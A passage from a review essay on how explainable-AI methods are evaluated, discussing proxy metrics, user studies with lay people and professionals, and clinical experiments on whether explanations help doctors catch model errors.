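| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The methods' ranking for huskies and wolves is the reverse of their ranking for the difficult photographs. If each task and each method could be described by a single positive number, the ranking would be the same for every task. The scores for the photographs differ only slightly, with about 30 people per condition, so that ranking may be due to chance. It is clearer that GradCAM helped a lot when the network relied on the background behind a husky or wolf, and did not help people understand the network's mistakes on the photographs. A hospital could not safely infer from one of these tasks how useful a method would be for another.

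Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), including Doshi-Velez, filled in a different grid in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*. It lists 12 qualities of an explanation against six purposes, and each cell shows how important people rated that quality for that purpose. The ratings came from 35 experts on explanation methods and, for five of the purposes, 32 members of the public with investing experience. Faithfulness scored 4.66 out of 5 for auditing a model but 4.10 for finding out what a system can do, where being easy to understand scored 4.24.

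The experts' ratings varied with the purpose, but showed no detectable difference between models for diagnosis, predicting reoffending, hiring, loans and investment. This fits the idea that very different fields can have similar needs. However, only about seven experts considered each field, so the survey could easily have missed a difference. It also measured opinions about explanations, whereas the matrix is meant to contain results.

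Existing experiments might fill some cells. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) lists 68 user studies of saliency maps with their tasks and outcomes. But such studies are hard to combine because researchers measure success in different ways. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey that attributes many of the inconsistent results to these differences. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) proposes a common way to describe tasks, but finds that many researchers did not report enough about their data for a comparison.

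In *Explanation from Specification*, Naik and Turán (2020) keep the factors but drop the matrix. They suggest asking users what kind of explanation they need and then designing a method to provide it. Chemists, for example, could request explanations in a query language they already use to describe molecules. This avoids hundreds of experiments, but it assumes that users know what will help them. The survey about animals casts doubt on that assumption because it shows how easily people may prefer what they already expect.

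### Matching the evaluation to the claim

In the meantime, Doshi-Velez and Kim advised researchers to match the type of evaluation to the claim. A team that claims to help doctors treat sepsis should test its explanations with doctors, or at least with people doing a closely related task, while one that claims only to have found a shorter rule can count the conditions. The proof that CORELS finds the best possible rule list is a good functionally-grounded result, but it is not evidence that a judge can use the list.

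Researchers have adopted the names of the three levels more readily than they have adopted this rule. Stefanowski reports that functionally-grounded evaluation dominates, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes application-grounded tests of feature attribution as rare. Of the 617 papers Moshkovitz and colleagues examined, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included user studies.

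Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, give a much lower figure. They found 18,254 papers that mentioned explainability or interpretability, searched them for terms suggesting human involvement, and confirmed a study with people in 128, or 0.7%. The search probably missed some user studies, and the total includes many papers that only touch on the subject. The 11% figure is a better estimate for machine-learning research mainly about explanation, though it leaves out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

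Papers without user studies don't necessarily break the rule, because a paper about faithfulness may not need one. But Moshkovitz and colleagues also found that 76% of the papers demonstrated or discussed a practical benefit of explanations. Some of those benefits, such as correcting a model automatically, don't depend on a user's understanding, but they are unlikely to account for most of the gap between 76% and 11%.

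Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed researchers and practitioners and found that only 11.8% had run user studies to check their explanations and 35.3% had used quantitative measures. Many did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that practitioners ignore the available measures because nobody has shown that the measures matter for real work. That is plausible, but people may also not know about the measures or not have time to use them.

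### Proposed revisions

Dembinsky and colleagues organised existing measures from 362 publications into 41 groups, using criteria such as the quality each one measures and the type of explanation it suits. Developers of the sepsis alarm could use this framework, VXAI, to find a measure of whether similar patients get similar explanations, instead of inventing one. But VXAI covers only functionally-grounded evaluation. It also puts experts and lay people in a single human-grounded category, so it does not distinguish a doctor treating a patient from a volunteer applying a rule, a difference that matters a great deal to a hospital.

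Moshkovitz and colleagues think the bigger problem is that researchers treat the levels as separate. In July 2026 they proposed "task-grounded objective evaluation", in which researchers may use an automated measure only after showing that it predicts people's performance at a particular task. For example, a hospital might suspect that shorter explanations help nurses respond to sepsis alarms faster. It would test this once with nurses, and if it were right, developers could use length to compare later versions of the explanation.

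This proposal mostly returns to a part of the old taxonomy that researchers neglected, since Doshi-Velez and Kim already wanted people to validate proxies. The main difference is that the new proposal validates a measure for one task at a time, whereas the matrix was supposed to reveal factors that carry over from one task to another. The narrower aim is more realistic, but each new task needs its own experiment.

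*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes interpreting such experiments by calculating the most an ideal decision-maker could gain from the available information, then comparing this with what people achieve. Suppose doctors decide correctly for 70 of 100 patients without an explanation and 72 with one. If ideal use of the explanation would give 85 correct decisions, it contains useful information that doctors are not using, and a clearer presentation might help. If ideal use would give only 73, the developers need an explanation with different content.

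*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible. The criteria are how precisely researchers describe an action and how well they have tested its effects. A developer might find that the sepsis alarm relies on which ward a patient is in, remove that input, and show that the alarm works better at other hospitals. This standard suits developers, who can change a model, but it is harder to apply to a defendant who wants to understand a risk score and cannot change the formula.

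Other proposals replace the participants with software. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained a model on the information that participants in a user study would see, including the explanations, and tested whether it could answer the study's questions. If the model fails, the explanation may not contain the answer, and researchers can drop it before paying participants. People may still fail to find the answer even when the model succeeds. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also treats simulatability as an automated measure, although forward simulation began as a task for people.

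In *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (November 2026), Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley went further and used multimodal models, which handle both text and images, as stand-ins for human users. They gave 14 models adapted versions of five earlier experiments with people and compared how the models and the people ranked the explanations. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, the average correlation was 0.65. It was highest, at 0.76, for predicting which explanations would make people want to see a film. It fell to 0.57 for an experiment in which 70 healthcare professionals used explanations to improve a model, where two of the models had a correlation of −0.50.

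The average correlation is well above zero, but each result alone is weak evidence. Three of the five experiments compared only three conditions, and a random order of three correlates positively with the right one half the time. The stand-ins are also least reliable when the choice is close. Suppose the rule helps doctors with two more patients per 100 than the SHAP chart does, but a model's results are off by four patients in the chart's favor. The model's results will then favor the wrong explanation. The same error would not change the choice if the rule's real advantage were ten patients, but a fairly small experiment with doctors could also detect a difference that large.

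A more basic objection is that Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as being understandable "to a human", and this method removes the human. Kenny and colleagues accept part of this, since they want stand-ins to complement user testing, not replace it. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people either, so the objection does not rule stand-ins out. But a stand-in is still a proxy, however human its answers sound, and researchers should check it against people doing the kind of task in question. A multimodal model may easily follow an explanation with 300 weights that no doctor could keep in mind, and the evaluation would then favor an explanation that nobody on a ward could use.

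## Whether cheap evaluations predict usefulness

A cheap test helps a hospital choose an explanation only if the explanation that does best in the test also helps doctors most. Few experiments check this directly. Several compare simplified tasks, stated opinions or formal scores with the decisions people make, and their results are mostly discouraging.

### Plates of food

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, showed people 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients. A simulated AI also answered, and it was wrong for a quarter of the meals. For half of the meals, the AI's explanation showed four similar meals, and for the rest it listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

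In one experiment, 183 people did forward simulation. The researchers told them the true fat content and asked what the AI would answer. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answer with an explanation, 19 saw only the answer, and 18 had no AI.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation most people preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
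| Explanation most people trusted more | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Correct when the AI made a mistake, with similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI made a mistake, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

People's preference between the two kinds of explanation reversed from one task to the other. Those who judged the meals also caught more of the AI's mistakes with the explanations they trusted less. Forward simulation did not reveal this difference, because people predicted the AI's answers equally well with both kinds.

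The people doing the simplified task preferred the explanation that exposed more mistakes in the real task, while the people making real decisions preferred the other. This is weak evidence that simplified tasks predict usefulness, because with only two explanations, a test with no predictive value would still pick the better one half the time.

Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks differ because nobody can predict the AI's answer without studying the explanation, whereas someone judging a meal can accept the AI's advice without doing so. A small follow-up study fits this account. Eleven people thought aloud while judging the meals, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as the people doing forward simulation had. Talking may have made them pay more attention to the explanations.

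The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so the findings are unlikely to be due to chance. But the participants were lay people with nothing at stake, and the AI was simulated, so the experiment provides little evidence about explanations computed from a real model. The two kinds of explanation also led to similar accuracy overall, since people did slightly better with the ingredients when the AI was right.

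In the experiment, people were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its answer alone, and 74% with its answer and an explanation. Without the 19 people who saw only the answer, the explanations would have appeared to add 28 percentage points instead of six. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning Methods*, criticise an earlier study of five anaesthetists for lacking such a group. The anaesthetists did better with a model and SHAP explanations than with neither, but nobody tested them with the model's predictions alone.

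### Apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested a model that people could read for themselves, whereas the food experiment tested explanations added to an AI's answers. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that computed a weighted sum of facts about each apartment. In the first three, the model used either two or eight facts, and its weights were either visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so differences between groups could come only from how the model was presented.

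The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. The others guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the apartment's price. As the researchers expected, people were best at predicting the two-input model with visible weights. They also reported slightly more confidence in this model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed it no more closely than the eight-input model with hidden weights. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better to follow the model they saw than to adjust its predictions.

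The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

Three further experiments examined this result:

- With 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth, visible weights again made the mistake harder to correct.
- When 1,000 people estimated every price before seeing the model, visible weights made no difference.
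- With 800 people who did not have to guess the model's prediction, the harm returned. It disappeared when a message on the screen pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

The researchers suggest that the weights distracted people from the odd apartment. That would explain why the message helped, and why people did better when they had already thought about the apartment on their own. If the researchers are right, an easy precaution for hospitals would be to ask doctors for their own judgement before showing them the model.

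A forward-simulation test would have favored the clear two-input model because its output was the easiest to predict. But people did not estimate ordinary prices better with it, and seeing the weights made a serious mistake harder to catch. People did worst with the clear eight-input model at predicting its output, following it and estimating prices, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

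This is weaker evidence against readable models than it may seem. The researchers designed the unusual apartment by reading the model's weights and seeing that the one for bathrooms was too high, much as the pneumonia team found the asthma rule. A readable model can therefore help a developer find faults even if it distracts a user who is deciding a single case.

The experiments covered one model, one neighbourhood and a few unusual apartments. People shown the two-input model could also see six facts that the model ignored, which may have made them doubt it. Lay people did not notice an unusual apartment without a message on the screen, but an experienced doctor might notice an unusual patient without one.

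### Alien recipes

In their experiments with rules for aliens, Lage and colleagues found that new concepts slowed people down but repeated conditions had no clear effect. This result is useful to developers, some of whom had worked on removing repetition. Participants also rated how hard each explanation was to use, and they generally gave worse ratings to the explanations that slowed them down.

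Opinions matched performance in this case, unlike in the food experiment. One reason may be that people could not answer the questions without using the explanation. Another possible reason, suggested by Lage and colleagues, is that online workers may simply have disliked whatever took longer, because they earn more per hour when they finish quickly.

In five of the six experiments, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to work out whether a change would alter the answer than to predict the answer. They also made more mistakes. A doctor who can predict a model's output from an explanation may therefore still struggle to say what would change that output.

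Since the patterns held for every kind of question, one simple test can predict the results of another. Lage and colleagues left to future work whether either test predicts success at finding errors or deciding when to trust a model.

### Fraud analysts

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested three professional fraud analysts on real payments to an online retailer instead of a simplified task. The retailer's model had given each payment a risk score, and the analysts reviewed payments the model was unsure about. They first saw only the payment details, then the details and the score, and finally an explanation as well. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, another feature attribution method.

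The analysts judged 62.0% of payments correctly with the details alone and 51.0% with the score, which is about as good as tossing a coin. With explanations, they judged 56.5% to 59.7% correctly, so the explanations seemed to recover some of the accuracy lost with the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe this gain as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues say it was not.

Amarasinghe and colleagues then repeated the study with the same three analysts. This time 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the retailer's real reviews, instead of half. The analysts could now pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they would at work, and they reviewed 500 payments in each condition instead of 200 or 300. Two new conditions used fake explanations, one listing random inputs and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

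The researchers also measured the money lost through wrong decisions. With the values they chose, the measure amounts to this:

*share lost = (0.8 × value of legitimate payments blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all legitimate payments)*

The 4 covers the sale itself and future sales worth three times as much. Blocking an honest customer costs 0.8 because the customer may pay another way and will probably come back.

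Suppose an analyst reviews 100 payments of $100, of which 15 are fraudulent. If she blocks ten legitimate payments and approves eight frauds, she is right 82% of the time and the retailer loses 9.4%. If she instead blocks four legitimate payments and approves ten frauds, her accuracy rises to 86%, but the retailer's loss also rises, to 9.8%.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, first study | Accuracy, second study | Share lost, second study | Seconds per decision, second study |
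|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| Details, score and random inputs | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| Details, score and irrelevant inputs | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

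In the second study, no real explanation significantly improved on the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts down. The fake explanations led to decisions about as good as the real ones did, even though the analysts rated the information in them much lower.

They also felt surer with real explanations. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME. Losses were largest with LIME, although the difference could be due to chance.

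Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different conclusions to the study's design, but not every design change could have removed the earlier benefit. The money measure cannot be the reason, because explanations did not improve accuracy in the second study either. The option to pass on a payment is also an unlikely cause, since analysts used it for only about 2% of payments with the score alone and 3% with real explanations.

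The fraud rate is a better candidate for explaining the change. Analysts who expect mostly honest customers will approve too many payments when half are fraudulent. But on a sample with 15% fraud, analysts with the first study's error rates would have been right about 72% of the time with the score alone and 78% to 81% with explanations, so the explanations would still have looked helpful. The fraud rate could therefore explain the change only by affecting how the analysts behaved, and it is unclear why it would have hurt them most when they saw the score alone.

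The simplest account is that the score-only result in the first study was unusually low. It was based on 200 payments, so chance could easily have moved it by five points. The analysts also saw the explanations last, when they had more practice.

Both studies used real experts on real data, so both were close to application-grounded evaluation, but only the second gave a realistic picture of the work. But it involved three people and one kind of payment, and it left out the feedback that analysts normally get. The model's predictions for these payments were uncertain, so an explanation may have had little to add. Neither study ran a forward simulation test on the same explanations, so we can't tell from them whether such a test would have predicted the result.

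### Eight versions of SHAP

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested formal scores against people's responses. They compared eight versions of SHAP, which differ in what they substitute for a missing input, such as zero, the average, or values from similar cases. Thirty-seven people made 3,735 reviews of cases involving card fraud, loans, income and health in pregnancy. For comparison, some cases had no explanation. The reviewers said how confident they were in each decision and whether the explanation was clear.

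No version reliably improved accuracy, but three raised confidence substantially. The version based on similar cases raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58% compared with no explanation.

The formal scores included measures of faithfulness, stability and sparsity, which is how much an explanation concentrates on a few inputs. None of them was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. The sparsest of the eight versions also did best on one of the faithfulness measures, but people tended to find it confusing.

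The sparsity result is less damaging than it seems because the screen always showed the four most important inputs, so a sparser explanation was no shorter to read. Lower confidence may also be good when an explanation does not make people more accurate. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that explanations could encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. Higher confidence alone does not prove this happened, because people can feel surer without following more bad advice.

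The experiment compared the formal scores with clarity and confidence, not with accuracy. No version changed accuracy much, so the formal scores had little variation in accuracy to predict. Only five of the 37 reviewers were professional fraud analysts, and decisions about stored cases harmed nobody, so the stakes were lower than in real fraud review.

### Unsound tests or missing links

These results could mean that the cheaper levels of evaluation are unsound. The food experiment gives good reason to doubt forward simulation, which makes people study an explanation that a busy doctor could ignore. Forward simulation would have the same problem on a ward. Asking users for their opinion is no more reliable, since the fraud analysts felt more confident with explanations that did not help them.

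The other reading is that nobody had done the work needed to make the cheap tests informative. Doshi-Velez and Kim had asked for evidence linking the levels of evaluation, but Buçinca and colleagues did not start from evidence that forward simulation predicts good judgements about food. They tested the common assumption that it does, and found that the assumption did not hold.

The second reading fits the evidence better. People could predict the clear apartment model's outputs, and that ability would be valuable to a field worker who has to apply a rule without a computer. But the same test poorly predicted who would catch the model's mistakes.

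But this reading can also be used to excuse any failed test by blaming a link that nobody has established. Nine years after Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper, Orgad and colleagues still argue that the field lacks criteria for success more than it lacks methods. Many researchers also still rely on opinions. For example, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026), in *XALIGN*, evaluated a tool for comparing explanations by asking three specialists what they thought of it, and described this as closest to application-grounded evaluation.

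On both readings, a hospital choosing an explanation now should distrust a cheap result unless someone has checked it on a similar task, but the two readings call for different research. If the cheap tests are unsound, researchers should go straight to experiments with doctors. If the links between cheap tests and real tasks are missing, researchers should give the same explanations to lay people in a simplified task and to doctors in the real one, then compare the rankings. That would take more than two explanations, and some would have to help doctors more than others, or there would be no real ranking to predict.

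## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

Several research teams have tested whether explanations help clinicians. As in the food and fraud experiments, the relevant comparison is with people who see only the model's prediction.

### Right and wrong advice

Appropriate reliance means following a model's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and it can get worse while average accuracy rises. In this invented example, a model chooses between two diagnoses for each of 100 patients and is right about 80 of them:

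| What doctors see | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice overridden (of 20) | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 64 | 12 | 76 |
| Prediction and explanation | 72 | 6 | 78 |

With the explanation, doctors diagnose two more patients correctly, but they accept 14 wrong diagnoses instead of eight. The explanation has made them agree with the model more often, whether it is right or wrong. If the hospital then used the model on a ward where it was right about only 60 of 100 patients, and doctors accepted its right and wrong diagnoses at the same rates as before, they would diagnose 72 patients correctly without the explanation and 66 with it.

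Some experiments cannot show whether explanations lead people to accept wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers used only cases in which the advice was correct, so an explanation that persuaded people to accept anything would have done well. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could have changed the results.

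### A deliberately biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately gave clinicians bad advice. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions and looked at chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

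Each clinician was meant to judge two patients alone and six with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the predictions came from a model with a systematic bias. A lottery assigned 226 clinicians to see image-based explanations as well, while the other 231 saw only the predictions. Clinicians working alone were right 73.0% of the time, and the table shows the change from that figure in percentage points:

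| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that a biased model's explanations revealed its bias by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians still did much worse with the biased model than with no model.

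Explanations seemed to recover 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, but the data were compatible with anything from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2. The experiment therefore does not prove that explanations were useless against the bias. But even a recovery of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about four points less accurate than if they had worked alone. The extra 1.5 points with the standard model are also weak evidence of a benefit, because the two groups' margins of error overlap widely.

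LIME had helped students notice that an image classifier relied on snow in the background, but those students were deciding whether to trust the classifier, whereas these clinicians were diagnosing patients.

### Brain scans

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (2024), tested a saliency map with 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, 21 of them still in training. The researchers asked each to read 25 brain scans and decide whether the tumour was a glioblastoma, the highest grade of glioma, or a lower-grade one. The neurosurgeons answered first unaided, then after seeing a neural network's prediction, and finally after seeing the map. The researchers had compared 16 explanation methods and picked SmoothGrad for the map as the most faithful to the network.

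Average accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map. The first gain was statistically significant, but the second could easily be due to chance. The network alone scored 88.0%, about the same as the doctors who had its help.

The published counts also separate the scans the network got right from those it got wrong:

| Correct answers by neurosurgeons | Network right (670 readings) | Network wrong (89 readings) |
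|---|---|---|
| Alone | 576 | 50 |
| With the prediction | 612 | 42 |
| With the prediction and map | 616 | 43 |

After seeing the network's prediction, the doctors corrected 36 answers and made eight new mistakes, in every case by switching to the network's answer. The map changed only 13 answers, nine of them for the better. When the network was wrong, the doctors got one more answer right out of 89 with the map.

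Jin and colleagues attribute this to the maps, which colour regions of the scan but give no reason and name no clinical feature, so they cannot help a doctor decide whether the prediction is mistaken. The order of the questions may also have mattered, since the doctors had already answered twice and may have been reluctant to change their minds again. Many also showed little interest in the maps. The researchers asked before showing each map whether the doctor wanted to see it, and 23 of the 35 doctors said yes for fewer than 30% of the scans. Doctors were more likely to say yes when they disagreed with the network, which is when an explanation is most useful.

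### Moles and melanomas

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, a German-led team, trained a neural network on skin images in which dermatologists had marked the signs they use themselves, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge (*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, 2024). The system diagnoses a melanoma if it detects at least two of these signs, and its explanation names them and outlines where they are.

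In the study, 116 clinicians sorted images into melanomas and harmless moles. Their average accuracy, counting both kinds of image equally, was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the system's diagnosis and 73.2% with the explanation added. The improvement from adding the explanation was not significant. With the explanations, however, the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%. They also agreed with the system's mistakes 67.9% of the time instead of 63%, though this difference too could be chance.

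A year later, a related team did find a significant gain in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, first with the AI's diagnosis alone and later with an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, or by less than half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

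Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. The new system was more accurate, and it showed only the sign it was most confident about, whereas the old one listed every sign it detected. The dermatologists also only had to diagnose, while the earlier participants had to rate their confidence and trust for each image as well.

There may also be little real difference between the two results, since a true gain of about two percentage points would be compatible with both. Practice could also account for part of the later gain, because everyone saw the explanations on their second pass through the same images. The researchers argue that doctors rarely remember medical images, but people can get better at a task without remembering particular cases. A group that saw the images twice without explanations would have shown how much of the gain came from practice.

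The 2025 system was more successful than the 2024 one but less transparent. The 2024 system based its diagnosis on the signs it detected, so a dermatologist who rejected a sign could see how that affected the diagnosis. The 2025 system outputs the diagnosis and the signs separately. This let the team train it on unannotated images, but it also meant the system could name a sign that had no part in the diagnosis.

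### A language model's reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared three kinds of written advice from GPT-4, an older language model. They randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups of 23 to 30, and each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group had no help. Each of the others saw one kind of advice: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

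| Advice | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help (percentage points) | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the text accompanying a wrong diagnosis was itself correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was significant. Step-by-step reasoning was also 7.2 points better than the diagnosis alone, with a confidence interval of 0.3 to 14.2.

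Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's errors. Their conclusion is convincing when the comparison is with radiologists who saw a list of five options. The researchers suggest that the list made radiologists less likely to think of a sixth. But radiologists who saw only a diagnosis followed wrong advice about as rarely as those who saw the reasoning, so catching more errors cannot explain much of the difference between those two groups.

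Better advice explains part of this result, because GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its steps, so that group had fewer errors to catch. In cases where all three kinds of output were equally right or wrong, accuracy was 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, 94.0% with the reasoning and 95.8% with the list, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. But this check leaves out the cases where the format made the most difference, and a separate analysis that adjusted for the model's mistakes still favoured the reasoning. The experiment is good evidence for asking a language model to reason step by step, but weaker evidence that reading the steps improves a radiologist's judgement.

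The reasoning did not have to be faithful for this to work, since radiologists could compare each step with the scan.

### Faulty explanations for insulin doses

Bad explanations can also harm clinicians who pay attention to them. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians to choose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients and compared the doses with those of three specialists. The average error was 1.14 units without help, 1.01 with a neural network's recommended dose, and 0.89 when the clinicians also saw an explanation based on a method related to SHAP. Adding the explanation did not significantly reduce the error compared with the recommended dose alone. Confidence, on a scale from 1 to 10, rose from 7.18 without help to 7.79 with the recommended dose and 8.49 with the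 explanation added.

For ten cases, the team secretly replaced the explanations with scrambled ones, which paired facts about the patient with the wrong effects on the dose. The benefit of the system shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for the four junior clinicians. The measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the drop may reflect lower confidence, which is reasonable when the explanations make no sense. With eight clinicians and ten cases, the result is only suggestive. It contrasts with the result for the fraud analysts, who decided about as well with fake explanations as with real ones, perhaps because they paid less attention to the explanations.

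The team corrected the real insulin explanations without changing the network, a weakness that this experiment could not reveal. After specialists reviewed early versions, the team penalised explanations that contradicted medical knowledge. In one example, a patient's blood sugar had risen after a cut in insulin, and the explanation showed this combination lowering the recommended dose. After the correction, it showed the combination raising the dose.

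If the network had learned to lower the dose, the corrected explanation would hide a dangerous fault. The same procedure could have removed the asthma pattern from the pneumonia network's explanation but left it in the predictions. So the specialists' agreement with the final explanations is not evidence that the explanations are faithful.

A faithful list of the inputs a model used can still mislead if the model leaves out something important. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023) studied CORONET, a tool that helps decide whether cancer patients with Covid-19 should stay in hospital. CORONET predicts how severe the Covid will be but does not account for cancer emergencies. Twenty-three health professionals judged five invented patients with CORONET's score and five with the score, a chart of earlier patients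 and SHAP values. In each set, the tool wrongly recommended sending one patient home. One of these two patients had kidney trouble three days after chemotherapy.

The explanations did not significantly change the participants' trust in the tool or their understanding of it. They appeared to reduce over-reliance for some people and increase it for others, but this evidence is inconclusive because each condition had only one misleading case and the two cases involved different patients. A clinician looking at a chart of SHAP values can catch such an error only by noticing that a fact about the patient is missing.

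### Interpretable models in the clinic

Most of these experiments tested explanations of black-box models. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026) comes closest to testing a simple model. In it, 20 physicians each assessed ten real patients with lung cancer and predicted whether treatment would control the disease, first alone, then with a logistic regression and its SHAP values. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65%, and both lung cancer specialists and other doctors got better at recognising patients whose disease would be controlled.

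This shows that a readable type of model can help doctors, but it doesn't show that readability was the reason, because the physicians never saw the prediction without the explanation, and they saw SHAP values instead of the formula's own weights. The 2024 skin cancer study comes closer to testing whether readability helps. Its system based each diagnosis on signs that dermatologists could check, and the comparison group saw the same diagnoses without the signs. Accuracy did not clearly improve in that study.

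None of these experiments compares clinicians using an inherently interpretable model with clinicians using a black box and a post-hoc explanation. Researchers could do so by choosing patients for whom the two models make the same predictions, including some wrong ones, and counting how often each group overrides the mistakes. They would also need to test each model on patients not selected this way, in case one is more accurate. Until someone does this, Rudin's preference for interpretable models has better support from developers who found faults in such models than from clinicians who used them to treat patients.

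### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they use different comparison groups. In the lung cancer and insulin studies, the clearest gains are over no help at all. Only the 2025 skin cancer study and the step-by-step reasoning show a significant improvement over the prediction alone, and in both cases something other than the explanation may have caused it.

The form of the explanation probably matters too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Several studies linked better decisions to explanations that show similar cases or name clinical concepts. Methods that highlight regions of the image had less clear effects on decisions and more often improved clinicians' opinions of the system. This fits the small effect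 of the maps on the neurosurgeons. But Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence methodologically fragile, and naming clinical features produced no clear gain in the 2024 skin cancer study.

Clinicians' experience does not consistently predict whether explanations help them. In the 2024 study, clinicians with more experience of examining skin under magnification gained slightly more from explanations, while those who rarely did it tended to do worse with them. In the 2025 study, researchers found no such relationship, but they measured experience in years rather than by how often clinicians used the technique. In the insulin study, junior clinicians gained most from good explanations and lost most from faulty ones. Beginners have more to learn from an explanation but are less able to tell when it is wrong, so whether it helps them may depend on its quality.

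The most consistent finding is that when the model's advice was wrong, explanations did not clearly help clinicians more than the prediction alone. This was true in the experiments with the biased model, the brain scans, the 2024 skin images and the language model. Hospitals therefore have little evidence that explanations protect against a model's errors.

### Two critiques and their replies

Two well-known critiques from 2021 had predicted much of this. In one, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued that thorough validation, inside and outside the hospital where a model was developed, can address worries about reliability without the problems that explanations bring. One such problem is confirmation bias. A doctor who sees a highlighted patch of skin looks for a familiar sign there, finds one, and assumes the model used it.

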